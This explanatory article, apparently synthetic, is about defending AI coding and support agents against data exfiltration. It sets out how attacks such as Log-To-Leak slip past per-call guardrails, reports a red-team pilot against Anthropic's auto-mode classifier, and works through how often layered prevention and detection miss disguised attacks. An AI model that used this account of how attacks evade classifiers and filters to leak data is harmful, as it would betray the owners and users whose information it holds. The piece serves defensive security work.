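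Zhang and colleagues conclude from failures like these that owners need monitoring across the entire system. They consider three alternatives and find limits in each. Red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose before release, covers only the attacks the testers think of. Guardrails, which check individual inputs, outputs or actions, can miss a danger that arises from their combination. Safety training improves the model but cannot make it perfect. Log-To-Leak is an example of what guardrails can miss, since each of its calls could pass a separate check and only the sequence is suspicious.

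Several of the proposed signals would show that prevention had failed. One is the share of high-impact actions that ran without a recorded approval. Another is a user with few rights triggering a tool call that requires many. A third is how soon people reverse an agent's actions, because frequent quick reversals suggest that the agent is acting wrongly.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it does not measure how many attacks such monitoring would catch. It also describes serious obstacles: harmless instructions can look like malicious ones, inspecting every step slows the system down, and the owner of a hosted model cannot see much of what happens inside the service. The argument shows that owners need monitoring as well as prevention, but not that monitoring should come first when they have time for only one.

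Detecting a failure can also improve prevention. Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An owner who investigates an attack that got through can likewise turn it into a rule or a test.

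### Combining the layers

If prevention misses a share *m* of attempts to send data out, and a scan of the agent's output detects a share *d* of those, the share that goes unnoticed is *m*(1 − *d*). Suppose *m* is 5.7%, the rate for auto mode in Anthropic's synthetic test, and *d* is 55%, a figure from an output filter that Chauhan and Revankar tested. Then 5.7% × 45%, or about 2.6%, of attempts go unnoticed.

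| Out of 1,000 attempts | If the failures are independent | If one disguise defeats both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention stops | 943 | 943 |
| Succeed, then detected | 31 | 0 |
| Succeed unnoticed | 26 | 57 |

Detection does not change the number of attempts that succeed, which is 57 in both columns, but in the better case it lets the owner respond to 31 of them. The filter could prevent those 31 leaks if it checked the agent's messages before they were sent, but it also flagged 8% of harmless prompts in the test. At a similar rate, it would hold back 80 of every 1,000 harmless replies from a support agent.

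These figures illustrate the calculation and do not predict what an owner would see. The 5.7% comes from attacks on Claude Code, while the 55% comes from public collections of attack prompts, mostly unrelated to coding. The calculation requires the filter's rate on attempts that auto mode had missed, which nobody measured.

Whether two layers fail together depends on what they check. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those 116, or 5%. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, so they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if the two had failed independently. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

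Chauhan and Revankar's tests include an example of the opposite. A filter on the agent's input detected 60% of attacks, and a search of its replies for planted credentials detected 30%. If the two had failed independently, together they would have detected 72%, but they detected 82%. Because they checked different text, each tended to catch attacks that the other missed.

An owner should therefore prefer layers that use different information. Anthropic designed auto mode so that one check looks for hostile instructions in tool results, while the classifier is given only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The support company could combine a narrow database account with a honeytoken in the credentials table. Disguising a token to get it past a text scanner would not help an attacker get around either one.

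Prevention also helps detection, because blocked attempts leave refusals in the log. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the block, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 44% of the time. In about 87% of those successes, at least one refusal would come first. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed trick usually fails again, but an attacker who keeps changing methods still leaves a series of refusals. If the harness pauses the session after the first few, it may stop the attacker before an attempt succeeds.
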